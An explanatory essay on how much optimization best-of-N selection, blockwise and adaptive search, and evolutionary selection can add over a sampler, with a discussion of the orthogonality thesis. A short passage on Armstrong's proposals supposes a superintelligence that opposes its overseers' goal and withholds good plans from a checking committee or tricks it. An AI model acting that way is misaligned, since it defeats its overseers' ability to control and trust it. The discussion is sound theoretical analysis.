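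The post also considers quality that is the sum of two independent parts, only one of which the selector can influence. If the parts vary equally, selection improves quality by about 30 per cent less than it would by acting on the whole. The same reduction applies when a proxy score measures only one of the parts. A rise in the sampler's average quality improves the selected output by the full amount, regardless of what the score can detect.

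In its post comparing best-of-N with reinforcement learning, OpenAI concluded that best-of-N is "only suitable for applying a small amount of optimization", because reaching just 10 nats requires some 60,000 draws. OpenAI typically uses reinforcement learning to go further.

A small amount of optimization from selection can still be useful. In the same post, OpenAI reports that human judges clearly preferred WebGPT's answers when it used best-of-4, which moves the distribution by at most 0.64 nats. Best-of-64, which moves it by no more than 3.2 nats, outperformed a version trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that this was partly because 64 attempts allowed the model to visit many more websites. If so, each draw gathered information as well as giving the selector another candidate.

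### Where the sampler's bits come from

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Pretraining doesn't involve selecting answers to a user's question, so it isn't obvious that it should produce a sampler on which selection works. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) try to explain why it does.

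Chen and colleagues define a *coverage profile*, which compares the model with a target distribution, such as one that solves the task well. The coverage profile at N is the probability that an answer drawn from the target is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model, so a low value means good coverage. They prove that with a number of draws proportional to N, best-of-N falls short of the target's success rate by an amount of the same order as this probability. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

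Pretraining aims at a different quantity, cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the model finds the training text on average. If we knew only the KL divergence from the model to the target, a standard bound would suggest a number of draws of about

N ≈ e^(KL/ε)

where ε is the failure rate we can tolerate. With a KL divergence of 2 nats and a tolerated failure rate of 10 per cent, that is e²⁰, or 485 million draws. The KL divergence of a whole answer generally grows with its length. An answer twice as long might then need e⁴⁰ draws, about 2 × 10¹⁷, and selection would be hopeless for anything longer than a few sentences.

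Results are better in practice. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph reasoning task and varied the problem length. The KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not get worse, and best-of-N succeeded. They also prove that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy.

A model's KL divergence can be infinite even when its coverage profile is very small. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million probability and none of the thousand training examples includes it. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the event a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. The coverage profile is still only one in a million, because the model fails to cover only that event.

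This result supports the view that the sampler provides most of the optimization, but it rests on the assumption that the training text already contains good answers with reasonable probability. Chen and colleagues see little hope of good coverage otherwise. Many of the bits credited to the sampler therefore came from the people who wrote the text.

Later training on rewards could add more. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers to problems in mathematics or programming, and training makes the correct ones more likely. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that the current recipe mostly preserves the range of problems the pretrained model could solve in repeated attempts, and *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that it can destroy part of that range. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity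 in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend the range if outside structure, such as a curriculum, makes the rewards informative on problems the model hardly ever solves. Unless such methods become the norm, much of what a reward-trained model can do will also come from pretraining.

### A sampler that prefers simple answers

A good proposal distribution can come from sources other than human text. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* (Dingle and Hutter, 2026) analyses a sampler that uses no information about the objective and favours candidates with short descriptions. The paper measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The sampler in effect runs random programs and proposes their outputs, so it proposes x with probability about 2^(−K(x)).

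Suppose the candidates are strings of n bits and exactly one is best. Uniform sampling takes 2^n draws on average to find it. The simplicity-weighted sampler takes about 2^K, where K is the complexity of the best string. If n is 100 and K is 20, the number of draws falls from about 10³⁰ to about a million, up to a constant factor. In the accounting identity, the sampler supplies 80 bits and the selector supplies 20.

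The advantage depends on the best candidate being simple. It must be simple if the objective and the set of candidates are, because a short program can then list every candidate, score each one and print the winner. For example, when the objective is the number of ones in the string, the winner is all ones. If the objective is to match a random string, the winner is that string, K is about n, and the sampler gives no advantage. It also loses very little, because no n-bit string has K much greater than n.

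The sampler needs fewer draws, but producing them may take an enormous amount of computation. The program that lists and scores every candidate is short, but it is an exhaustive search, and a sampler that runs it must perform that search itself. Dingle and Hutter acknowledge that they ignore the computation needed to generate the samples. They also note that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, that approximations to it may be slow and inaccurate, and that the method's practical value remains to be seen.

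The Speed prior, a computable alternative, penalises programs for running a long time. Each doubling of the running time adds a penalty of roughly one bit, so a program that checks all 2^n candidates loses about n bits, which cancels its whole advantage. A simplicity-weighted sampler therefore saves work only when some short program finds the answer quickly. The accounting identity measures how many bits the sampler supplied, but not how much computation it took to produce them.

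### The choice of reference measure

Much of what the 2,812 bits in the token example measure would not normally be called planning. Almost no random string of tokens is a sentence, so under a uniform reference measure, grammar and any spelling that the vocabulary leaves open count as optimization. Suppose, for illustration, that fluent English leaves a writer 3 bits of freedom per token, which makes about 2⁶⁰⁰ fluent texts of 200 tokens, and that all of them are equally likely. Getting from random tokens to fluent text then takes 2,522 bits, or 89 per cent of the total, and a model that wrote fluently about irrelevant subjects would be credited with all of them.

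An ordinary text model is a stricter reference. If the 2³⁰⁰ acceptable answers are all fluent, the model produces one of them with probability 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the total is 300 bits, of which the sampler supplies 290. The next table shows the results for several reference measures, with the same sampler and the same thousand draws. The first row treats the answer as 800 characters, each a letter or a space, and the fourth uses an older model that answers the question acceptably once in a million tries.

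| Reference measure | Total bits | From the sampler | From selection | Selection's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters and spaces | 3,504 | 3,494 | 10 | 0.28% |
| Random tokens | 2,822 | 2,812 | 10 | 0.35% |
| Fluent text on any subject | 300 | 290 | 10 | 3.3% |
| An older model with the same question | 20 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The sampler itself | 10 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

Selection's share of the optimization ranges from less than a third of one per cent to all of it, although every row describes the same system. The sampler's contribution is even negative, at −3.3 bits, when measured against a better model that succeeds once in a hundred tries. Whether the sampler supplies "nearly all" the optimization therefore depends partly on the baseline we choose.

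Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised the same difficulty in a different way. One complained that if optimization is a matter of surprise, anyone who completely understands an optimizer will find its results unsurprising and must conclude that it isn't optimizing. Another replied by citing Yudkowsky's observer, who believes that no optimizer is present. This answers the complaint, but people must still decide what they would expect without an optimizer.

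Another commenter proposed Kolmogorov complexity as a basis that would not depend on anyone's beliefs. This would remove some of the arbitrariness, but an object's complexity still varies, up to a constant, with the choice of computer, and nobody could calculate the resulting shares exactly. Kolmogorov complexity would also give a language model credit for grammar, as a uniform measure does, since most short programs do not print English.

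Selection supplies 10 bits in every row of the table. It can't contribute more than log N, whatever the reference measure, because the limit compares the output distribution only with the sampler. This is a good defense of the view if the claim is that selection cannot make up for a poor sampler, but it does not justify the percentages, which can rise or fall a hundredfold with the reference measure.

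The reference measure also drops out when we compare two samplers. If one succeeds with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, the difference between their contributions is

log(p₁/m) − log(p₂/m) = log(p₁/p₂)

and m has disappeared. Replacing a model that succeeds once in a million tries with one that succeeds once in a thousand is worth 10 bits under any reference measure, and it saves the user a thousandfold increase in draws. Put this way, the view makes a claim that people can check by counting successes: that better samplers have brought, or will bring, larger gains than anyone could afford to buy with more draws.

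One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the presser's standards and one that produces a taco. Under Yudkowsky's measure, pressing the first button counts as far more optimization, although both are equally easy to press. If we treat the pair of buttons as the sampler and assume a random press is equally likely to hit either, the rest of the credit goes to whoever built the buttons, and choosing the right one is worth only one bit, even though that choice makes a very large difference to the outcome.

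## The view that the selector's few bits decide the goal

A selector working on a language model's output has the same kind of influence as the person choosing between the two buttons. The model supplies thousands of bits, but they make good plans more likely for many goals at once, so something else has to determine which goal the system serves.

Armstrong describes an extreme form of this arrangement. Most people held at gunpoint would put all their ability into whatever the gunman ordered, although the threat would not make them more intelligent. Armstrong suggests building the roles of gunman and captive into a single AI, in which one component measures progress toward a goal and punishes or erases the rest of the system if it detects none. That component "need not be particularly intelligent", since it only has to tell success from failure.

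Suppose a sampler writes plans that serve a goal U with probability 1/1,000 and plans that serve a rival goal V with the same probability, and no plan serves both. A selector that recognises plans for U gets 3,000 draws. The chance that none of them serves U is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the selector returns a plan for U about 95 per cent of the time. If we replace it with a selector that recognises plans for V, the system returns a plan for V just as often. The first selector returns a plan for V only when no draw serves U and its fallback choice happens to serve V, which occurs about once in 20,000 runs.

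According to the accounting in the previous section, the sampler contributes nearly all the optimization in both systems. But both systems use the same sampler, so it can't explain the difference between them.

### How much the output reveals about the goal

Each selector moves the distribution by 9.2 bits, and most of that goes into avoiding the 99.8 per cent of plans that serve neither goal. To find out how much of it distinguishes U from V, suppose somebody picks the goal G at random, gives it to the selector and shows us only the output X. The *mutual information* I(G;X) is the average amount we learn about G by seeing X. If Q_G is the output distribution for goal G and Q̄ is the average of these distributions over all the goals, then

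I(G;X) = average over goals of KL(Q_G‖Q̄)

The log N limit concerns the distance from the sampler P, not from Q̄. To connect the two, we split the logarithm of the density ratio:

log(Q_G/P) = log(Q_G/Q̄) + log(Q̄/P)

Averaging over outputs and goals gives

average KL(Q_G‖P) = I(G;X) + KL(Q̄‖P)

The last term can't be negative, so the mutual information is at most the average KL divergence from the sampler, which is at most log N − (N−1)/N. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) uses the same step to bound how much a learning algorithm's output reveals about its training examples. The argument works for any selector, as long as the sampler doesn't depend on the goal.

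With 3,000 draws, the output can therefore carry at most 7.0 nats (10.1 bits) of information about the goal. The equation also shows how each selector's 9.2 bits divide. In the next table, all goals are equally likely, the plans that serve each goal have a total probability of 1/1,000, and no plan serves two goals.

| Number of possible goals | Bits that identify the goal | Bits common to all the goals |
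|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 8.24 |
| 10 | 3.15 | 6.03 |
| 100 | 6.27 | 2.92 |
| 1,000 | 9.19 | 0 |

When U and V are the only possible goals, the selector uses less than one bit to choose between them and the other eight to find a plan that serves either. With a thousand goals, every plan serves exactly one, and the selector uses all its bits to tell the goals apart. The claim that the selector's few bits decide the goal is literally true only in the last case. In the others, the selector uses most of its bits for work it would have to do for any of the goals.

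There can't be more than a thousand such goals, because the probabilities of their plans add up to at most 1. More generally, selection can't make any output more than N times as likely as it was under the sampler. So if there are K equally likely goals, an observer who guesses the goal from the output is right with probability at most N/K. For a million goals and 3,000 draws, that is 0.3 per cent. If the goals are mutually exclusive, the system's average success rate has the same upper bound, because anyone who saw a successful plan could name its goal. Fano's inequality, the subject of *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), is the usual way to turn mutual information into a limit on guessing, but here it gives a much weaker bound of 56 per cent.

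So the limit on how much competence a selector can add also limits how finely it can specify a goal. A goal that takes a page to describe can influence the output only by determining which of the 3,000 plans is selected. Two selectors with very different goals behave identically whenever both rank the same plan first.

### Fifty bits that unlock a million

A selector can supply very few bits and still have a large effect. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization a system can gain from one bit of observation. He also measured optimization as mutual information, meaning the number of bits an onlooker could learn about a system's goal from the outcome, when the system is given a random goal and acts on it.

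He conjectured that each extra bit of observation could add at most one bit of optimization. This holds in a simple case where the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a hidden coin toss and 1 if it doesn't. The system has no influence on the outcome without seeing the coin, but if it sees the coin, it can choose either outcome, so one bit of observation has given it one bit of control.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, with help from readers. A channel can carry a million-bit message, but the sender has to include a 50-bit password, and if the password is wrong the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who has to guess is right once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so on average the channel conveys about a billionth of a bit. If the sender knows the password, the channel conveys a million bits, so fifty bits of observation multiply the sender's influence by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

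An older theorem seems to conflict with this, but it limits entropy reduction, which doesn't measure the sender's ability to choose an outcome. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), proved that each bit a controller gathers about a system adds at most one bit to the entropy reduction that the best controller without observations could achieve. Entropy measures how unpredictable a state is. Without the password, the sender can't choose the outcome, but the outcome is already very predictable because the receiver almost always gets zeros.

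Best-of-N can produce the same jump. Suppose a language model has the message in its prompt and copies it correctly every time, but guesses the password at random. A selector that can test passwords needs about 10¹⁵ draws on average, and it moves the distribution of actions by 50 bits. The receiver then gets a million-bit message that the user chose, instead of zeros.

Bits of selection over actions therefore measure how unlikely the chosen action was under the sampler, not how much it affects the world. The outcome may depend on that action a great deal or hardly at all. The KL divergence between the actual outcomes and those the sampler would have produced is still 50 bits, because the sampler would have got this message through once in 2⁵⁰ tries. We get the million bits only when we measure how much the outcome reveals about what the user wanted.

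The example doesn't break the limit on mutual information, because the prompt contained the message, so the sampler already depended on the goal. If only the selector knew the message, the goal could affect the outcome only through the choice among N actions. The outcome could then carry at most log N nats of information about the goal, however large the channel's capacity. The selector could still decide whether a message went through, but it would have very little control over the message's content.

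### The condition on the orthogonality argument

In 2013 Yudkowsky summed up the predictor-plus-objective argument in a line that *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes: connecting predictions about paperclips "to motor output" makes a paperclip-seeking agent. But predictions can only rank actions that something has proposed, and in best-of-N the sampler has to propose a good action at least once in N draws. If each draw has probability p of being a good plan for U, the system's success rate is at most N·p. It can reach 50 per cent only if p is at least about 0.7/N, and 95 per cent only if p is at least about 3/N. Sampling and selecting therefore gives a competent agent for U only if the sampler proposes good plans for U with a probability of roughly 1/N or more per draw.

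The two-goal example assumed that both goals met this condition. If plans for V had a probability of one in a million, a selector for V would succeed only 0.3 per cent of the time with 3,000 draws. Anyone could still choose V as the goal, but matching the success rate of the selector for U would take about 3 million draws, a thousand times as many.

In Armstrong's version, the human-level AI has to meet the condition, because it must list the actions before it can ask the Oracle about them. If the list contains only ordinary human ideas, the combined system picks the best of these with superhuman foresight, which may still make it a formidable agent. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, a program that picks moves at random proposes the best one with probability 1/30, and with 90 draws a perfect evaluator would find it about 95 per cent of the time. Nearly all the chess knowledge in this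 system is in the evaluator, although choosing one move from 30 provides less than 5 bits of information. When the possible actions are few enough to list, coverage is no obstacle and the Oracle argument works well. The condition is much harder to meet when an action is a long, detailed plan.

A failure to meet it wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form that Arbital describes, for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need involve no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Both forms are about the whole range of possible designs, and the article concedes that particular designs can be hard to give particular goals. For instance, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, would be hard to convert into one that cares about creating diamonds in the outside world. A fixed sampler with a selector is also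 just one design. However, when it fails for a tractable goal, the cause is a difficulty that the strong form leaves out. People might know how to achieve U, and a sampler trained on other subjects might still almost never suggest a way to do it.

Some critics deny that goals can be separated from intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. It also argues that scenarios in which a language model develops dangerous instrumental goals are highly unrealistic, because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate.

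For a sampler, this argument is about coverage. A mind shaped by one set of needs may rarely think of good plans for anything else, which would put p far below 1/N for most goals. But evolved abilities may also serve goals they didn't evolve for. In an Arbital thought experiment, aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, although nothing in human evolution involved paperclips. The evolutionary argument gives a good reason to expect uneven coverage, but how uneven it is for a given sampler is an empirical question.

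A sampler with its own aims is a harder case. Armstrong also considers pairing a superintelligence with a committee of human-level AIs that are committed to a goal G and check everything it does. The committee is a selector, so it can only choose among the actions the superintelligence proposes. If the superintelligence opposed G, it could ensure that it almost never proposed a good plan for G, and careful checking couldn't add the missing plans. Armstrong acknowledges a different weakness, which is that a vastly superhuman system might trick any committee. That problem comes from errors in the score.

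### Whether N can be unlimited

One reply to the condition is that N has no limit in principle. A language model gives a positive probability to every text it can write, so with enough draws it would write any plan that fits within its output length. A perfect selector would then find the plan, whatever the goal.

This argument may be enough for Nick Bostrom's thesis as he intended it. In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claimed only that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, not that people could easily build one. But with unlimited draws, the predictor no longer matters. A generator of random letters would also write the plan eventually, so the argument shows only that an exhaustive search will find a good plan if one exists.

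The resulting system also probably wouldn't count as intelligent. Like Yudkowsky, Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean efficiency, and exhaustive search is extremely inefficient. Showing that exhaustive search could serve any goal doesn't show that an efficient system could.

Armstrong makes better use of unlimited resources by using them only once, for design. He imagines an agent with impossibly large computing power designing an ordinary-sized AI to pursue a goal G as well as possible. If the agent succeeds, the design exists, even though the agent itself never could. Anyone who denies the thesis has to hold that even this designer must fail for some G, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim. The same argument works with best-of-N as the designer, since unlimited draws would produce any design that can be written down.

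The argument supports the claim that efficient agents with strange goals can exist, but it doesn't show whether an existing sampler would propose one within a feasible number of draws. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complains that advocates often go from claiming that a dangerous AI is possible to claiming that it is likely, and the reply that N is unlimited can lead to the same mistake. If good plans for U have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under a sampler, an agent for U is possible in principle, but nobody will get one by drawing from that sampler.

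### Stating the goal in the prompt

In practice, anyone who wanted plans for making paperclips would ask the model for them, rather than draw plans on every subject and discard nearly all of them. Asking changes the proposal distribution. If it raises the probability of a good plan from 1/1,000 to 1/2, five draws will include at least one good plan 97 per cent of the time, whereas the unprompted model would need thousands of draws to match that rate. The prompt then supplies about 9 bits that selection would otherwise have to supply.

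The KL limit still applies if we measure from the prompted model. Beirami and colleagues prove their bound for each prompt separately, so it also holds on average over any mixture of prompts. But the limit on mutual information relied on the sampler being the same for every goal, which is no longer the case. A single draw from the prompted model can already reveal a great deal about what the user wants.

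A weaker limit replaces it. Anyone who knew the prompt would already have whatever information it gives about the goal, and by the earlier argument the selector's choice could add at most log N to that. So

information about the goal in the output ≤ information in the prompt + log N

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a prompt of 50 tokens can carry up to 780 bits, while selecting the best of 3,000 draws can add only about 10. For a user who can describe what they want, the prompt is a far better place to specify it than the selector.

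The prompt and the selector can also conflict. Suppose the prompt asks for plans for U, so that half the proposals are good plans for U and only one in 100,000 is a good plan for V. A selector for V with 3,000 draws now succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, down from 95 per cent. Its goal is the same and it ranks the candidates just as accurately, but the prompt has already largely determined the outcome.

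This weakens the claim that the *selector* decides the goal, but not the claim that a little information can direct a great deal of competence. A few hundred bits of prompt can redirect a model whose abilities took an enormous amount of text to produce. Prompting also makes the orthogonality argument more practical, since one model can serve many goals without an astronomical number of draws.

But the argument then needs a different assumption. The original construction required only that good plans turn up among the predictor's proposals, whereas the prompted version requires the model to respond to the stated goal by proposing good plans for it. This can fail if developers have trained the model to refuse such requests, because it then writes refusals instead of plans. It can also fail if nobody represented in the training text knew how to achieve the goal, because the model may then write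 fluent, relevant plans that wouldn't work. Selection succeeds only if working plans still make up about 1/N of what the prompted model writes.

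## The view that the limit binds only one-shot selection

A user who selects more than once may still be able to get a plan that the model would write far less often than once in N attempts. Suppose the user asks for 16 versions of the plan's first paragraph and keeps the best, then asks for 16 continuations and keeps the best of those, and so on to the end. Because the user never draws 16 complete plans from the original sampler, the log N limit applies to each choice separately, and the series of choices can move the finished plan much further from the sampler than any single choice could.

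### Selecting in blocks

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, turned this idea into a method for language models. The model writes several continuations of a fixed number of tokens, a scorer ranks the partial answers, and the model carries on from the one that ranks highest. Beirami and colleagues proved that with N candidates per block,

KL ≤ (average number of blocks) × [log N − (N−1)/N]

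The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each conditioned on the text before it. The log density ratio is therefore a sum with one term per block, and the average of each term is at most the one-shot limit.

For an answer of 200 tokens with 16 candidates per block, the model writes 16 × 200 = 3,200 tokens however the user divides the answer into blocks, and only the number of scores changes.

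| Blocks | Tokens per block | Scores needed | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 16 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 50 | 64 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 320 | 53 |
| 200 | 1 | 3,200 | 529 |

With 20 blocks the limit is 53 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for choosing among 16 whole answers. Moving the distribution by 53 bits in one step would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ whole answers. The last row is too optimistic for a real model, because such a model often has only a few likely next tokens, so many of the 16 draws would be identical.

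The distribution can move that far without the answers getting any better. A score for a partial answer is useful only if it predicts how good the whole answer will be. Mudgal and colleagues use the *value function*, the average reward the base model would get if it finished the answer from that point. One way to learn it is to have the base model complete many answers and train the scorer to predict each final reward from the first part of the answer. They report that blockwise selection reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates per choice. A tenfold saving corresponds to about 3.3 bits in one-shot selection, a small part of what the ceiling would allow.

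A combination lock shows how much depends on the partial scores. The lock has 20 dials with 16 settings each, and a thief spins the dials at random. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief needs 16 spins per dial on average, or 320 in all. If the lock stays silent until all 20 dials are right, the thief needs 16²⁰ attempts on average, or about 10²⁴. Learning a value function from practice attempts wouldn't help with the silent lock, because every attempt would fail, leaving no successes to learn from.

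### The ceiling for adaptive search

Blockwise selection fixes each block permanently before moving to the next. Adaptive search in general can use all the scores so far to decide what to try next, and its limit grows linearly with the number of scores rather than logarithmically.

A player of Twenty Questions who halves the possibilities with each question can identify one object out of 2²⁰, or about a million. Twenty yes-or-no evaluations can therefore supply up to 20 bits, while one-shot selection from 20 draws can supply at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

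No search can get more than N bits from N yes-or-no answers. If a fair coin replaces the evaluator in the same search, it has a 1/2^N chance of giving the same N answers. The evaluator therefore can't make any output more than 2^N times as likely as the coin would, so the KL divergence between the two searches' output distributions is at most N bits. If each answer can take m values, the same argument gives a limit of N·log₂ m bits.

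Whether a search comes near this ceiling depends on what it can learn from the evaluator's answers. Suppose the target is a hidden string of 20 binary digits, and the evaluator compares two strings and reports which has more digits right. A search can then flip one digit at a time, keep each flip that helps, and find the whole string after 20 comparisons. The best of 20 random strings would have only about 14 digits right.

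If the evaluator reports only whether a string is exactly right, the answer is nearly always no, so each answer carries about 0.00002 bits at first. Even the best search strategy has only about a 20 in a million chance of finding the target in 20 tries.

### Dawkins's weasel

Richard Dawkins gave the best-known demonstration of repeated selection in his book *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His program starts with a random string of 28 characters and copies it many times with occasional errors. It keeps the copy closest to the phrase METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL and repeats the process with that copy. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, the phrase takes 28 × log₂ 27 ≈ 133 bits to specify. A random typist would need about 10⁴⁰ attempts.

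Suppose each generation has 100 offspring. Choosing the next parent can make any outcome at most 100 times as likely as picking one at random would. With random picks, the string stays random and matches the phrase with probability 1/27²⁸, so after G generations of selection the probability is at most 100^G/27²⁸. Reliable success requires 100^G to reach 27²⁸, which takes 133.1 bits / 6.64 bits per generation = 20.04 generations, so at least 21. The lower limit of log N − (N−1)/N allows only 5.2 bits per generation and raises the minimum to 26.

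Dawkins reported three runs, which reached the phrase after 43, 64 and 41 generations, roughly two to three times the 21-generation minimum. The comparison is loose because he didn't give the number of offspring.

The last few letters explain much of the difference. Suppose each character has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the parent has 27 of the 28 characters right. About one copy in 2,000 corrects the last character without spoiling any others. A generation of 100 children therefore succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, and the last character takes 21 generations on average. In most of those generations no child is better than the parent, so selection adds nothing.

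At this final stage, success is only 11 bits away. The accounting we used for language models would attribute the other 122 bits to the sampler. But the sampler is just the parent string plus copying errors, and almost all of that string's resemblance to the phrase came from earlier selection. The program began with a sampler that had no information about the phrase, and selection supplied all 133 bits, though never more than log₂ 100 bits in one generation. This is a counterexample to the view that the sampler must supply nearly all the competence. Training a language model on its own selected outputs can build up a sampler in a similar way.

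Breeding is still an inefficient way to use the scores, because the program uses them only to find the best child and discards the other information they contain about the phrase. A search that changed one position at a time would need at most 26 tries per position, or 728 in all, because a rise in the score would identify each right letter. The theoretical minimum for breeding is 26 generations of 100, or 2,600 strings.

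### Information limits in natural selection

For decades, biologists have studied the same problem in evolution: how quickly natural selection can add information to a genome. Yudkowsky gives a simple account in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If two parents have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection keeps one child in eight, which is 3 bits. For mammals, he suggests roughly 1 bit per generation as a total for the whole gene pool, not an amount per animal.

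Yudkowsky then estimated how much information selection could protect from copying errors. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base in 10⁸ per generation, and he argued that removing each harmful mutation requires one death on average. On that basis, selection could maintain about 10⁸ meaningful bases, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per base.

Yudkowsky's simulation failed to reproduce this result. Wei Dai, a reader, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could support grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the information. Under Yudkowsky's argument, the information should have grown only with the inverse of the rate, and halving the rate would only double it. Yudkowsky added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation. He kept the broader claim that evolution gains only a few bits per generation, which he thought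 fitted the observed pace of evolution.

Watkins derived an inverse-square law in *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008). He imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. For many generations she chooses which flies breed. She then releases the flies, and her colleague Bob catches one and reads its genome. The most information Alice can send this way is the channel's capacity. We earlier measured how finely a selector can specify a goal by the mutual information between goal and output. The capacity is the largest value of that mutual information over all choices of goals.

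Watkins models a genome as a string of bits that each mutate with probability u per generation, while the fitter half of the population breeds. In short genomes that selection keeps free of errors, the capacity is at most about 0.69/u bits. In very long genomes with sexual reproduction, it is about 0.115/u² bits. If u is one in a thousand, the capacities are about 690 bits and 115,000 bits.

In a long genome, selection makes each position only slightly more likely to hold the favoured digit. Alice's message is spread across the genome, as in an error-correcting code, so a single mutation does little damage. Watkins's model exaggerates the mixing, since a child can inherit each position from a different parent. Without sexual reproduction, the capacity is only of the order of log N/u, where N is the population size, and an asexual population would have to be exponentially large in 1/u to match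 the capacity of a sexual one.

Watkins's result concerns how much information selection can maintain. The older starting point for how fast selection can accumulate information is a 1957 result by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a blog post by Fruit of Preterition, explains this result in terms of information. While a favoured gene variant spreads, the population's average fitness is below what it would be if everyone had the variant. Haldane added up this shortfall over the generations until the variant had taken over. For a variant that starts at frequency p₀, the total is −ln p₀, or 6.9 if one individual in a thousand has it at first. A stronger advantage means a larger shortfall per generation but fewer generations, and the two effects cancel. The total is also the number of nats a selector would need to find the variant by drawing individuals at random.

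Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, showed that the simple account is too strict. They measure information as the KL divergence between the possible states of the population with selection and without it, and they prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k·N·C

Here N is the population size and C is the average cost of selection, the KL divergence between a parent drawn with selection and one drawn without it. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. In Yudkowsky's example, C is 3 bits because each survivor is eight times as likely to become a parent as a random newborn. He sets the limit at those 3 bits, but selection acts on the draw of every parent in a new generation. In a population of 1,000 with two parents per child, the ceiling is therefore 6,000 bits.

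A population gets close to this ceiling only when selection on each gene is weak. A new variant carried by one individual would take over the population by chance alone with probability 1/N. Selection can raise that probability slightly with a very small C, and it then gains up to N bits for each bit of C. If a breeder instead allows only the carrier to reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but selection gains just one bit per bit of C. According to Hledík and colleagues, earlier work found much stricter limits because it ignored chance and so described only this second case.

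They estimate that their ceiling would let selection in humans add up to 600 bits per generation, given an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03 bits. Over a million generations, that would be 6 × 10⁸ bits, or a tenth of the most the human genome could hold. They think this much is unlikely to have accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and therefore had a high cost, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

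Weak selection also maintains more information in the genome per bit of selection. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a favoured and an unfavoured variant. Selection of only 0.0012 bits per generation maintained 88 bits of information, about 50 times as much per bit of selection as strong selection on single genes would maintain at that mutation rate. Each gene held less than a tenth of a bit, meaning that its favoured variant had a frequency of about two-thirds instead of a half.

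Sexual reproduction makes this possible by combining variants that selection has favoured in different individuals. Without it, selection acts on all of an individual's genes together, as it does on the letters in Dawkins's program, and much less information survives. Hledík and colleagues have a general limit on how much information selection can accumulate but not on how much it can maintain, and they regard the second question as open.

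### Evolving programs with a language model

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, and its 2025 successor AlphaEvolve apply repeated selection to computer programs. A language model reads one or more earlier programs and writes a changed version. An evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the system adds it to an archive that supplies programs for later prompts. The model stays fixed, but the prompts change, so the proposal distribution changes too.

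AlphaEvolve writes one new program in each iteration. *TurboEvolve* (2026) argues that this is inefficient, since one bad candidate can waste a prompt, a model call and an evaluation. It instead prompts the model for several distinct candidates in a single response.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether such systems do better than plain repeated sampling. AlphaEvolve isn't open to outside users, so they ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They compared it with best-of-N and with a sequential method that shows the model a random subset of the earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

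Best-of-N matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential method did so on six. The next table shows the results for five of them.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Best-of-N | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
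| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

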